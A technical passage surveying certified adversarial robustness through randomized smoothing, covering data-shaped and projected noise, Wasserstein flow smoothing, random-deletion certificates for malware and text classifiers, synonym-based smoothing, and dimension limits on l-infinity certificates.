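### Noise shaped by neighbouring data

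Randomized Manifold Smoothing, the method of Niazi and colleagues, shapes the noise to match the data instead of maximizing the certificate. It rests on the idea that natural images vary in relatively few directions, so most round noise produces changes that never occur in practice. For each input x, the method works as follows:

1. Find the 500 training examples nearest to x.
2. Compute their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the examples vary along them. Let λ_j be the variance along direction j.
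3. Draw Gaussian noise with variance σ²λ_j along each of these directions and no noise in any other direction.
4. Run the classifier on 100 noisy copies and compute the usual radius r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

At radius r, the certified region extends r√λ_j along direction j, where √λ_j is the standard deviation of the local variation in that direction. A radius of 0.5 therefore allows a perturbation of up to half a standard deviation along any single direction.

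The tests covered recognising smiles in CelebA photographs, labelling each pixel of a face by part (such as eyes or hair), and classifying ImageNet images from the concept features described earlier. The next table shows certified accuracy as a percentage, which for face labelling is the percentage of pixels.

| Task | Noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile recognition | Round | 72.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
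| | Shaped | 92.0 | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Face labelling | Round | 90.5 | 26.9 | 27.0 |
| | Shaped | 94.0 | 84.3 | 67.8 |
| ImageNet concepts | Round | 45.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Shaped | 68.6 | 63.8 | 47.2 |

In the CLIP retrieval test described earlier, the correct caption ranked first for about as many images with shaped noise at σ = 0.1 as without noise (41.3%). The test did not compute certified radii.

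### Comparing equal amounts of noise

These comparisons overstate the benefit of shaping the noise, because round noise is much larger than shaped noise at the same σ. At σ = 0.5, the round noise on a CelebA image had a typical length of 194, compared with 30 for the shaped noise.

Niazi and colleagues acknowledge this and report a fairer comparison in an appendix. They scaled round noise to match the length of the shaped noise, first over all pixel values and then only within the directions spanned by the neighbours. The table gives certified accuracy for smile recognition on the same 100 images.

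| Noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round, original length | 72% | 45% | 45% |
| Round, scaled to the length of the shaped noise | 92% | 80% | 47% |
| Round within the neighbours' directions, same length | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| Shaped | 92% | 91% | 86% |

At σ = 0.5, the gap between round and shaped noise is 46 percentage points. Reducing the amount of noise accounts for 35 of them, restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions adds 9, and matching the variance in each direction adds 2, which is only two images. At σ = 1.0, the choice of directions accounts for 35 of the 41 points.

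The 45% for round noise is also a misleading measure of robustness, because under heavy noise the network classifies every image as "not smiling", which is correct for 45 of the 100. Standard smoothing relies on training the network on noisy images, but this network had no such training.

A constant answer also receives the largest possible radius, which is 1.5σ with 100 noisy copies. At σ = 0.5, the collapsed classifier reached this limit, with an average radius of 0.750. The average radius with shaped noise was 0.678, but it is measured in units of local variation, so the two radii are not comparable.

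### What the ellipsoid contains

Niazi and colleagues describe the certified region as an ellipsoid within the subspace of retained directions. A CelebA image in these tests has 150,528 values, and the 500 neighbours span at most 499 directions. The ellipsoid therefore has no thickness in the remaining 150,000 or so directions, and it contains no l2 ball of any size. Changing one pixel by one grey level, or rounding the image to whole grey levels, almost always moves the image outside the ellipsoid.

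Within the retained directions, the ellipsoid is fairly large. The local standard deviation has a root mean square of about 2.7 across these directions, so a radius of 0.678 corresponds to an l2 change of about 1.8 in a typical one. Round noise of the same length could certify an l2 radius of at most 0.12, but in every direction.

Even so, the region does not reach the neighbouring images, because each neighbour differs from the group's average along many directions at once. If the 500 neighbours span 499 directions and each direction is measured in its own standard deviations, every neighbour is 22.3 units from the average. A certificate of radius 0.678 centred on the average would cover 3% of that distance. At σ = 1.0, where the average radius is 1.16, it would cover 5%. The certificate covers a moderate change in one natural direction, or many tiny changes together, but not the difference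 between one face and another.

### The noise at the altered input

The guarantee applies when x and x' are both smoothed with the noise chosen for x. In the paper's words, the smoothing distribution is "held fixed while the input moves". A deployed system that receives only x' would look up the neighbours of x' and compute new directions from them, so the theorem does not cover its answer.

Even a small change in the noise can break the proof. The guarantee applies if x and x' have exactly the same neighbours, because they then have the same noise. If even one neighbour differs, the noisy images of x and x' will generally lie in different subspaces, and a random noisy image has zero chance of falling where those subspaces intersect.

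The TV distance between the two smoothing distributions is then 1, the largest possible value, so a base classifier could predict class A for every noisy copy of x and for no noisy copy of x'. Real networks are unlikely to behave like this, but a smoothing certificate is supposed to hold for every network.

Niazi and colleagues also prove that, under suitable assumptions, the estimated ellipsoid approaches an ideal local one as the data grows. This result concerns how accurately the method estimates the directions at x, and it does not bound how much the noise can differ between x and x'.

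The certificate is still valid for the narrower purpose of auditing. An auditor who has the original image x can keep the noise fixed and test how stable the network's vote is when x varies in natural directions. A deployed classifier could use the same guarantee only if it could apply the noise for x when it receives the altered image x'.

### One subspace for every input

A simple way to make the guarantee sound is to use the same directions for every input. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, use the principal directions of the whole training set. They keep 450 of 3,072 directions for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The classifier projects an image onto these directions, adds independent Gaussian noise of equal variance to each coordinate, rebuilds an image from the coordinates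 and classifies it.

If U is the matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, the certificate covers every x' with ‖Uᵀ(x' − x)‖₂ < R. This distance comes from the feature map φ(x) = Uᵀx, so it is a pseudometric and the same formula applies to every input. The smoothing distributions for x and x' differ only by a shift, which is the case Cohen and colleagues' proof covers.

Projected smoothing removes the components in its discarded directions before classification, so its certified region is unlimited in those directions, except that pixel values must stay within their range. Manifold smoothing certifies no change in its unused directions because it passes those components to the classifier without noise.

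The discarded directions matter for security. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an ordinary network using only directions that contribute little to the variation in the data. These attacks succeeded about as often as attacks that could use any direction, provided they could change each pixel by roughly four times as much. People could still easily recognize the altered images.

The methods are compared by the volume of the certified region, as a share of the cube of all possible images. These shares are so small that the table gives the base-10 logarithm of their median over correctly classified images. The figure for ANCER is optimistic because it was computed without the memory needed to make its certificates valid.

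| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log volume | SVHN accuracy | SVHN log volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round noise on pixels | 87.8% | −4377 | 92.6% | −4280 |
| ANCER without memory | 87.4% | −3881 | 91.2% | −4031 |
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | −3175 | 91.4% | −1578 |

On CIFAR-10, the certified region's volume is 1,202 orders of magnitude larger than with isotropic noise. Because the images have 3,072 dimensions, this is equivalent to making the region about 2.5 times as wide in every direction. On SVHN, the equivalent increase in width is about 7.6 times.

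However, almost all of the extra volume comes from changes that the projection removes before the classifier receives the image. Within the retained directions, the certified radii were similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so an attacker who works within those directions faces about the same limit.

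## Distances that add up the cost of moves: Wasserstein and edit distance

A transformation distance describes a change to the whole input with a few numbers. Many other changes consist of separate small moves, such as shifting some brightness to the next pixel or replacing a word. The natural distance from x to x' is then the smallest total cost of moves that turn x into x'.

Adding up the cost of moves suits smoothing, because a proof about one move extends to many. If every move of cost c changes the smoothing distribution by at most k · c in TV, then by the triangle inequality, moves with a total cost of t change it by at most k · t. The TV condition therefore holds with ψ(t) = kt, and the certified radius is (p_A − 1/2)/k.

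A least-cost distance also obeys the triangle inequality, because moving from a to b and then from b to c is one way of getting from a to c. Splitting a change into smaller steps therefore cannot reduce the total distance, although it can for cosine distance and squared LPIPS. The distance is symmetric only if undoing a move costs as much as making it.

### Moving brightness between pixels

*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) gave the first certificate of this kind for images. It scales each image so that its pixel values sum to 1 and treats those values as amounts of mass. The Wasserstein distance between two images is the least cost of moving mass to turn one into the other. If mass travels only horizontally and vertically, any way of moving it can be broken into moves between neighbouring pixels, where the cost of each move is the amount of mass moved. The guarantee from Kumar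 and colleagues for shifted datasets also uses Wasserstein distance, but between collections of inputs rather than individual images.

A flow lists the net amount that crosses between each pair of neighbouring pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest l1 norm of any flow that turns x into x'. To smooth a classifier, Levine and Feizi apply random flows to the image, with independent Laplace noise of standard deviation σ for each pair.

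A 2×2-pixel image has four pairs of neighbours. In the table, h₁ and h₂ are the random rightward flows in the top and bottom rows, and v₁ and v₂ are the random downward flows in the left and right columns.

| Pixel | Original x | Attacked x' | Noisy copy of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.40 − h₁ − v₁ |
| Top right | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 + h₁ − v₂ |
| Bottom left | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 + v₁ − h₂ |
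| Bottom right | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 + h₂ + v₂ |

The attacker has moved 0.03 of mass from the top left pixel to the bottom right. This takes two steps, so the distance is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. Many flows produce the same x', because moving mass around a loop changes no pixel, so the distance is defined by the flow with the least total movement.

Flows add up exactly. Applying a random flow to x' gives the same image as adding 0.03 to h₁ and v₂ and applying the result to x. The attack therefore shifts the noise by an l1 length of 0.06. A shift of l1 length ρ changes the probability of any event under Laplace noise by a factor of at most e^(√2ρ/σ), and Levine and Feizi derive the certified radius

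ρ = σ/(2√2) · log(p_A/(1 − p_A)).

With σ = 0.1 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.078, and the attack falls within it. The classifier only draws random flows, so it never has to compute the minimum-cost flow.

The radius can be larger with the same noise. As with differential privacy, class A keeps its majority at p_A = 0.9 until the factor reaches 5, which gives a radius of σ/√2 · log(1/(2(1 − p_A))), or 0.114 in the example.

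A simpler method adds Laplace noise to the pixels and converts the resulting l1 certificate into a Wasserstein certificate. The l1 distance between two normalized images is at most twice their Wasserstein distance, so the Wasserstein radius is half the l1 radius. Levine and Feizi compared the two methods on MNIST. They reported radii for mass that travels in straight lines, which meant dividing the flow radius by √2. The median certified radius is the largest radius at which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

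| σ | Accuracy, noise on flows | Median radius | Accuracy, noise on pixels | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |

At equal σ and p_A, the flow certificate is only √2 times larger. The measured gap is wider because noise on flows leaves the image easier to classify. For example, the total brightness of a 10 by 10 patch may show whether a stroke of the digit passes through it. Independent pixel noise changes this total with a standard deviation of 10σ. Noise on flows changes it with a standard deviation of 6.3σ, because flows inside the patch leave the total unchanged and only the 40 flows across its border affect it.

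The certified changes are still tiny. Shifting a whole digit sideways by one pixel changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1, about 76 times the best median certified radius of 0.0132. The improved formula would raise that radius to 0.023. On CIFAR-10, the best median radius was 0.00022, at an accuracy of 77.6%, which is enough to move about two thirds of one average colour value to a neighbouring pixel.

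An attack that Wong, Schmidt and Kolter designed for this distance needed a median radius about a hundred times the certified one to fool the smoothed MNIST classifier. Part of that gap may come from the attack being weak, since Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, built a stronger one that reduced the average radius needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network from 0.44 to 0.135.

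Hu and colleagues also found a flaw in the threat model. Normalization removes overall brightness, so a dimmed image is at distance zero from the original. When they divided every pixel value by 30, a network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the MNIST test set. A smoothed classifier that first normalizes its input gives both images the same answer, as with cosine distance. Hu and colleagues instead limit the attacker to images with the same total brightness as the original.

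Random flows never change an image's total pixel intensity. Without normalization, if an attack brightens one pixel by a single grey level, the noisy copies of the attacked image never match those of the original, and the certificate gives no protection. For colour images, Levine and Feizi's proof requires the attacker to preserve each channel's total.

Later papers reuse the construction. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes the space of flows more generally and develops its own certification method. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) tests the smoothing as a defence for time series. In one dimension, only one flow leads from x to x', and the Wasserstein distance equals the l1 distance between running totals. The Wasserstein distance is then a feature-map distance like TVD, with running totals in place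 of neighbour differences.

### Deleting elements at random

Computer files and texts need a different kind of noise. An l_p norm cannot compare sequences of different lengths, and adding 0.3 to a word or a machine instruction makes no sense. Edit distance counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness in edit distance using only random deletions. It deletes each element independently with probability p_del, gives the rest to the base classifier in the original order, and takes a vote over many such samples.

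Deletion is enough because it can remove the evidence of any edit:

1. Line up x and x' so that they differ by r edits.
2. Use the same random choice for each pair of aligned elements, including an element and its substitute. Elements that the attacker inserted or deleted have no partner and get their own random choice.
3. If all the edited elements are deleted, x and x' leave the same sequence. This happens with probability p_del^r.
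4. The TV between the two smoothing distributions is therefore at most 1 − p_del^r, and the probability of class A at x' is at least p_A − 1 + p_del^r.

Class A keeps its majority up to

r = ⌊log(1.5 − p_A)/log(p_del)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p_del = 0.9 and p_A = 0.9, the certificate covers 4 edits. Adding up the effects of single edits, each at most 0.1, would cover only 3, because that sum ignores the chance that several edited elements survive together.

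Huang and colleagues derive the same radius with a more detailed proof. They take the longest sequence that deletions can produce from both x and x'. Each deletion pattern that leaves only elements of this sequence in x can be paired with one that leaves the same elements in x'. The probabilities of the two patterns differ by a factor of p_del^(|x'| − |x|), where |x| is the length of x. They then assume the worst case for all unpaired patterns.

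This accounting gives larger radii for a restricted attacker. In the example, the certificate covers 5 edits if the attacker can only insert and 15 if the attacker can only delete. When the attacker deletes r elements from x to get x', smoothing x deletes the same elements with probability p_del^r. The noisy copies of x in which this happens have the same distribution as the noisy copies of x'. The rival classes have a total probability of 0.1 at x, so they have at most 0.1/p_del^r at x', which stays below one half up to r = 15.

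The Neyman–Pearson argument could give larger radii, but Huang and colleagues consider it intractable here. The argument needs the probability of every possible remainder under both x and x', and many deletion patterns can leave the same remainder when elements repeat. Sets of points are easier because they have no order. Huang and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues obtained an exact certificate for insertions, deletions and substitutions of points in a point cloud.

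### Malware and the limit on the radius

Huang and colleagues tested deletion smoothing on malware detection, where an attacker can edit a malicious program's bytes until a detector accepts it. They used MalConv, a neural network that reads a program as a sequence of bytes. Without smoothing, it correctly classified 98.9% of programs in the Sleipnir2 dataset. The last column of the table gives the largest radius the formula allows, a radius reached only when every noisy copy gets the same answer.

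| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, certified accuracy was 91% at a distance of 128 bytes. Checking every program within that distance would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of the model. Edits of this size matter in practice because an attacker could use them to evade most of the rules in a widely used detection set. When Huang and colleagues ran those rules on a second malware collection, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes each.

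The median radii are at or just below the largest possible radii, which depend on the deletion rate, so a more confident classifier would hardly help. At high deletion rates, the largest radius is about 0.69/(1 − p_del), so the certificate only covers edits that leave an average of at most 0.69 edited elements in the base classifier's input. At a rate of 99.5%, the largest radius is about 138 bytes. A program of 250,000 bytes then keeps about 1,250 bytes after deletion, and if 138 bytes were edited, an average of 0.69 of them remain.

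The largest radius, as a share of the sequence, is therefore about 0.69 divided by the number of elements that remain. This explains why the median certificate at 99.5% covers only 0.06% of a file. Certifying changes to 10% of a long sequence would require a classifier that can work from about seven elements.

Two adjustments help when the designer knows more about the attack. Attackers gain little from making a harmless program look malicious, so the designer can lower the voting threshold for the malicious class, which shifts protection from harmless programs to malicious ones. This raised the median radius for malicious programs to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. The method can also delete whole machine instructions instead of bytes, so changing several bytes of one instruction counts as a single edit.

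Smoothing also helped beyond the certified radius. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, and four of them succeeded less often against the smoothed detector than against the unsmoothed one.

### Words instead of bytes

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extend the method to several classes. If p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's probability, the radius becomes

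r = ⌊log(1 − (p_A − p_B)/2)/log(p_del)⌋.

They deleted words from English texts and used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, as the base classifier.

| Task (average length) | Share of words deleted | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (38 words) | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| Film reviews (231) | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
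| Spam (228) | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (270) | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news (385) | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

Film reviews lose the most accuracy and have a small radius for their length. Their sentiment can depend on a single adjective, which is usually missing from a noisy copy with nine tenths of the words deleted. Spam and unreliable news have many clues spread over the text, so the vote is nearly unanimous even with a tenth of the words. Edit distance is also a poor guide to meaning when one word decides the sentiment, because changing "good" to "bad" is one edit, just like correcting a misspelling. If a one-line review has a certified radius of 1, the classifier must give it the same label after that word is replaced with its opposite.

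The smoothed models also resisted real attacks better than ordinary ones. Under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, the ordinary model's accuracy on film reviews fell to 8.0%, while the smoothed model's was 54.0%.

A single deletion rate does not suit texts of different lengths, since a long text can lose a larger share of its words and still be clear. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with the length so that roughly the same number of words remains. To keep about 25 words, the rate is 90% for a text of 250 words and 95% for one of 500. The largest possible radius is 6 at the 90% rate and about 13 at the 95% rate.

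Noise that depends on the input undermined several image certificates, because x' may receive different noise than x does. The problem is manageable here because the rate depends only on length, which a deployed system can measure from x', and r edits change the length by at most r. For every combination of up to r insertions, deletions and substitutions, the procedure bounds the vote at the resulting length, using the rate for that length.

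The adaptive rate increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average compared with the fixed rate of *CERT-ED* and with an older method that masks words. Accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points. The median number of texts inside the certified region grew by a factor of up to 10³⁰. A few additional edits are enough to produce a factor that large, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each one multiplies the number of reachable texts by several million.

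Two papers from 2026 use the same bounds for other purposes. *Certified Circuits* studies circuits, the parts of a neural network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. The parts they find depend on the examples they use. The method deletes random examples, repeats the search, and certifies the parts that would stay in the circuit after a limited number of edits to the dataset. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* tries to avoid the computation that sampling requires, which is 2,000 model runs per text in its smoothing baseline. Its guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over inputs rather than for each one.

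Lipschitz networks offer certificates without sampling. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) applies the argument about single moves to the network itself. It bounds how much one character edit can change the scores of a convolutional network, then multiplies that bound by the number of edits. Inside the network, where characters have become vectors, the paper uses a version of edit distance that counts an insertion as the length of the inserted vector and a replacement as the distance between the old and new vectors.

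Certifying a text this way takes about a hundredth of a second or less. On news topics, the best network was right on 74.8% of clean texts and had a certified accuracy of 38.8% for one edited character and 13.9% for two. Testing every possible one-character edit showed that the network withstood all of them on 62.1% of the texts, so the bound is loose. The bound also does not cover transformers, the design behind current language models, because they group characters into larger units before processing them and have no overall limit on how fast their outputs can change.

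### Synonyms chosen by cosine similarity

Edit distance counts every substitution as 1, whatever the new word means. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) allows only substitutions that preserve the meaning. It adjusts a word embedding to move words with opposite meanings apart, then counts two words as synonyms if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The attacker may replace every word with one of its synonyms.

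This is a cosine threat model on the input. The attacker can replace each word with another whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original, which means a cosine distance of at most 0.2 or an angle of at most 36.9 degrees. Smoothing has been able to certify robustness against this kind of attack since 2020, a year before Kumar and Goldstein listed cosine distance as an open case for continuous inputs.

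The smoothed classifier replaces each word with a random choice from its replacement set, a list of up to K similar words. If two synonyms have replacement sets of the same size, the TV between their random replacements is the share of words that the sets do not have in common. Let q be the smallest overlap between a word's set and that of any of its synonyms. When the attacker changes R words, the two smoothing distributions overlap by at least the product of the R smallest values of q in the text. The TV is at most

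1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R,

and the certificate holds if p_A − p_B is more than twice this amount.

Suppose every overlap is 95%, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. The product stays above 0.6 for up to nine replaced words. Gaussian noise on the word vectors would do much worse, covering only one replacement at σ = 0.5. If the vectors have length 1, replacing one word can move its vector by 0.632, which is within the certified radius of 0.641, but replacing two can move the joined vector by 0.894.

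Ye and colleagues prove that their bound cannot be improved using the class probabilities alone. For Gaussian noise, the TV bound underestimated the radius because the density ratio takes many values. Here, a noisy text is either equally likely under both inputs or possible under only one of them. The worst classifier assigns class A to all the texts that the attack makes impossible, so class A's loss of probability equals the TV.

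Certifying a 231-word film review against the replacement of every word requires an average overlap of about 99.8%. An overlap this high is possible because words without synonyms cannot change, and because of how Ye and colleagues build the replacement sets. They group each word with its synonyms, then add the synonyms of those words, and so on until there are no more to add. If the group has at most K words, it becomes the replacement set for all its members, so replacing one member with another leaves the smoothing distribution unchanged.

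The linking has the same effect as cutting an arc into small steps. Two words can each be within 36.9 degrees of a third and still be more than 70 degrees apart, but the smoothed classifier treats all words in a small group as interchangeable. For larger groups, the replacement set contains only the K members closest to the word. K therefore determines how much meaning is lost, as results for a convolutional network on film reviews show.

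| K | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 67.5% |
| Certified accuracy | 65.6% | 77.3% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 65.1% |

With BERT, a larger pretrained model, certified accuracy rose to 87.4%. An attack had reduced an unsmoothed BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. On Amazon reviews, certified accuracy was only 24.9%, up from 14.0% for the best earlier method. *CluCERT* (2025) uses similar smoothing for large language models, masking random words and filling the gaps with similar words.

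### Why overlap is easier to compute for words

The synonym certificate needs only a finite list of overlaps between replacement sets. A program can compute the overlap for every pair of synonyms once, store the results, and multiply the relevant ones for each new text. Multiplying them is valid regardless of how the base classifier combines the words, because each word receives independent noise.

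The same shortcut isn't available for LPIPS, because nobody can list the images within a given LPIPS distance of a photograph, and changing one pixel affects activations that also depend on many other pixels.

Random replacement also produces real words, so a pretrained model can process the noisy text. Adding noise to the embeddings of a text or an image usually produces vectors that correspond to no input.

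The finite list is also the synonym certificate's main weakness, because a misspelled word, a synonym missing from the table or one inserted word takes the text outside the certified region. *Text-CRS* (2023) tries to cover more attacks by describing synonym replacement, reordering, insertion and deletion as combinations of a change in word order and a change to the embeddings. It adds noise suited to each attack and reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7%.

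Together, these certificates do not give a certificate for edit distance. According to Huang and colleagues, *Text-CRS* certifies an edit distance of zero for any text longer than two words, because the certified region contains only some of the texts that are one edit away. Deletion smoothing covers all the texts one edit away, but it has to allow for any word being replaced with any other. As a result, it certifies a few edits where the synonym method can certify a change to every word.

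## How dimension limits the certificates

Synonym smoothing can cover a change to every word because many words belong to small, separate groups. The image counterpart is the l∞ threat model, in which an attacker changes every pixel value slightly. Steps of one grey level connect black to white, so grey levels do not form separate groups and the noise has to blur the whole range. In 2020, several papers proved that the noise required grows with the number of pixel values in the image. Their results also limit which perceptual distances pixel noise can certify.

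### The noise an ImageNet certificate needs

A common test lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 grey levels, or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by that much gives a change of l2 length 0.031 · √150,528 = 12.2, so Gaussian smoothing needs a certified l2 radius of 12.2 to cover every such change. Even at p_A = 0.99, that radius requires σ = 12.2/2.33 = 5.2, more than five times the full range of a pixel value. If all 100,000 draws gave the same class, σ would still have to be 3.2.

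Some of the image survives this noise, because averaging neighbouring values reduces the noise. Averaging over a block of 16 by 16 pixels and three colour channels lowers its standard deviation to 0.19. The base classifier gets roughly as much information as a noisy grey thumbnail of 14 by 14 pixels would give it, and it has to pick the right one of a thousand classes 99% of the time.

Smaller inputs require a much smaller l2 radius and less noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so certifying against the same attack requires an l2 radius of 1.74 and σ = 0.75. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies robustness to changes in only about 15 to 25 features of network traffic, so converting from l2 to l∞ divides the radius by four or five, compared with 388 for the photograph.

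### Choosing the shape of the noise

Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, but the l∞ ball is a cube whose corners are √d times as far from the centre as its faces, where d is the number of values in the input. Noise of another shape might therefore suit the l∞ ball better. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* works out the best shape, starting with noise that is uniform over a region of volume 1.

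An attack shifts this region, and the largest loss of probability is the share of the shifted region that falls outside the original one. For a tiny shift, that share equals the length of the shift times the area of the shadow the region casts in that direction. The best region minimizes this product in the direction that most helps the attacker. It is a Wulff crystal, a shape the physicist George Wulff used in 1901 to describe how crystals grow.

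The Wulff crystal is a ball for an l2 attacker and a cube for an l1 attacker. In high dimensions, an l1 attacker removes about 1.65 times as much probability from a ball as from a cube of the same volume. Uniform noise over a cube also did better than Laplace noise in experiments on ImageNet, with a certified accuracy of 55% compared with 48% at an l1 radius of 0.5, and 25% compared with 14% at a radius of 4.

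For an l∞ attacker, the optimal noise shape, called the Wulff crystal, is a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron in three. It has no simple description in higher dimensions, but a ball does almost as well. A cube does badly because its shadow is largest along the diagonal, where the l∞ attacker can move furthest. At ImageNet's size, a small change to every value moves about 235 times as much probability out of a cube as out of a ball. Gaussian noise already has round level sets, so a better shape would improve the certificate only slightly.

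The optimality theorem concerns inputs with p_A barely above one half. To rule out a better noise distribution in general takes a different argument.

### Why averaging exposes the attack

Suppose the attacker adds ε to each of the d pixel values, and the noise on each value is independent with standard deviation σ. The attack shifts the average of the noisy values by ε, while the standard deviation of that average is only σ/√d. A base classifier that uses only this average will detect the attack once ε is a few times σ/√d.

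If the noise is also symmetric, Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a limit on the certified l∞ radius:

ε ≤ σ / √(2d(1 − p_A)).

At p_A = 0.99, this is 7.1σ/√d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves that, for a broad class of independent noise and every l_p norm with p above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

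Noise that varies the brightness of the whole image would hide this particular attack, because its average does not shrink. But the attacker can also add ε to some values and subtract it from others, in a huge number of patterns. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that no additive noise can hide all of them cheaply. Let δ be the lead over the runner-up above which the certificate must hold, whatever the base classifier. The proof has four steps:

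1. For every allowed change v, the TV between the noise and the same noise shifted by v is at most δ. Otherwise, some base classifier would have a lead above δ and still change its answer.
2. Consider only the part of the noise that lies along v. If a shift of length s barely changes a distribution on a line, the distribution must be spread over distances comparable to s. Its mean square is at least s²(1 − δ)/(200δ²).
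3. Choose patterns of +ε and −ε that are at right angles to one another. If d is a power of two, there are d of them, each with an l2 length of ε√d. For any other d, a slightly smaller version of the construction gives at least d/2 patterns.
4. By the Pythagorean theorem, the mean squared length of the noise is at least the sum of its mean squares along all these directions.

The result for l∞ is

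E‖η‖₂² ≥ ε²d²(1 − δ)/(800δ²),

where η is the noise. The average mean square per pixel value therefore grows in proportion to d. Blum and colleagues then remove the noisiest value and apply the theorem to the rest, over and over. This shows that 99% of the values need noise of this order, so a designer cannot confine the noise to a corner of the image. For other norms with p above 2, the required mean square grows as d^(1 − 2/p), and for p = 2 it does not grow at all.

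The next table applies these results to the ImageNet attack of 8 grey levels. Each entry is the smallest noise standard deviation (or root mean square) per pixel value that the result allows, assuming one rival class has all the remaining probability.

| Noise covered by the result | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 9.5 | 5.2 |
| Any symmetric noise, independent for each value | 5.4 | 1.7 |
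| Any additive noise | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The noise in the last row is far below what ImageNet classifiers already tolerate, so Blum and colleagues' theorem does not by itself rule out a useful certificate for this attack. They did not try to optimize the constants, but the theorem does establish how fast the noise must grow with d, and Gaussian noise grows at the same rate. Other noise can therefore beat the Gaussian only by a factor that does not grow with d.

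Hayes finds the same trend in noise designed for larger p. With p = 4, the density of the noise on each value z is proportional to exp(−(z/σ)⁴), and a shift δ gives a KL divergence of

(‖δ‖₄/σ)⁴ + 2.03 · (‖δ‖₂/σ)².

The noise suits l4, but an l2 term remains, and the l2 length of a change can be d^(1/4) times its l4 length. At p_A = 0.99, the certified l4 radius falls from 0.12σ for a CIFAR-10-sized image to 0.045σ for an ImageNet-sized one. This drop is weaker evidence than a general lower bound, because it concerns one family of noise and a certificate that is not tight. *Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) extends the dimension limits from independent noise to a large family of distributions.

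### A limit for every norm

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* also proves a limit that holds for any norm, even if the noise varies arbitrarily from one input to the next. It treats smoothing as a map from images to probability distributions and measures the distance between distributions by total variation (TV). A certificate requires nearby images to have similar distributions. But some classifier must still be able to tell apart the distributions of images at distance 1 or more, because otherwise the noise has destroyed too much information.

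A number called the cotype-2 constant limits how well any map can do both. For a given norm, it is the smallest C such that every list of changes v₁, …, v_n satisfies

average of ‖±v₁ ± … ± v_n‖ ≥ (1/C) · √(‖v₁‖² + … + ‖v_n‖²),

where the average is over random signs. Take d changes that each alter a different pixel value by 1. In l2, their combination has length √d, and so does the square root on the right, so C = 1 is enough. In l∞, the combination has length 1 while the square root is still √d, so C must be at least √d. TV behaves like l2 in this respect, and no map can reproduce l∞ distances in it without a large distortion.

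The theorem limits the certified radius to at most K · (s/ℓ)^(1/4)/C, where K is a universal constant, s is the amount by which p_A exceeds one half, and ℓ is the difference in probability by which distant images must remain distinguishable. The theorem applies when s/ℓ is below a fixed constant. The limit is of order 1/√d for l∞ and a constant for l1 and l2.

The condition on distant images is quite demanding in l∞, although the paper calls it very mild. Two photographs that differ only in one pixel value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are at distance 1, so some classifier must be able to tell their noisy copies apart, which is not necessary for recognizing dogs.

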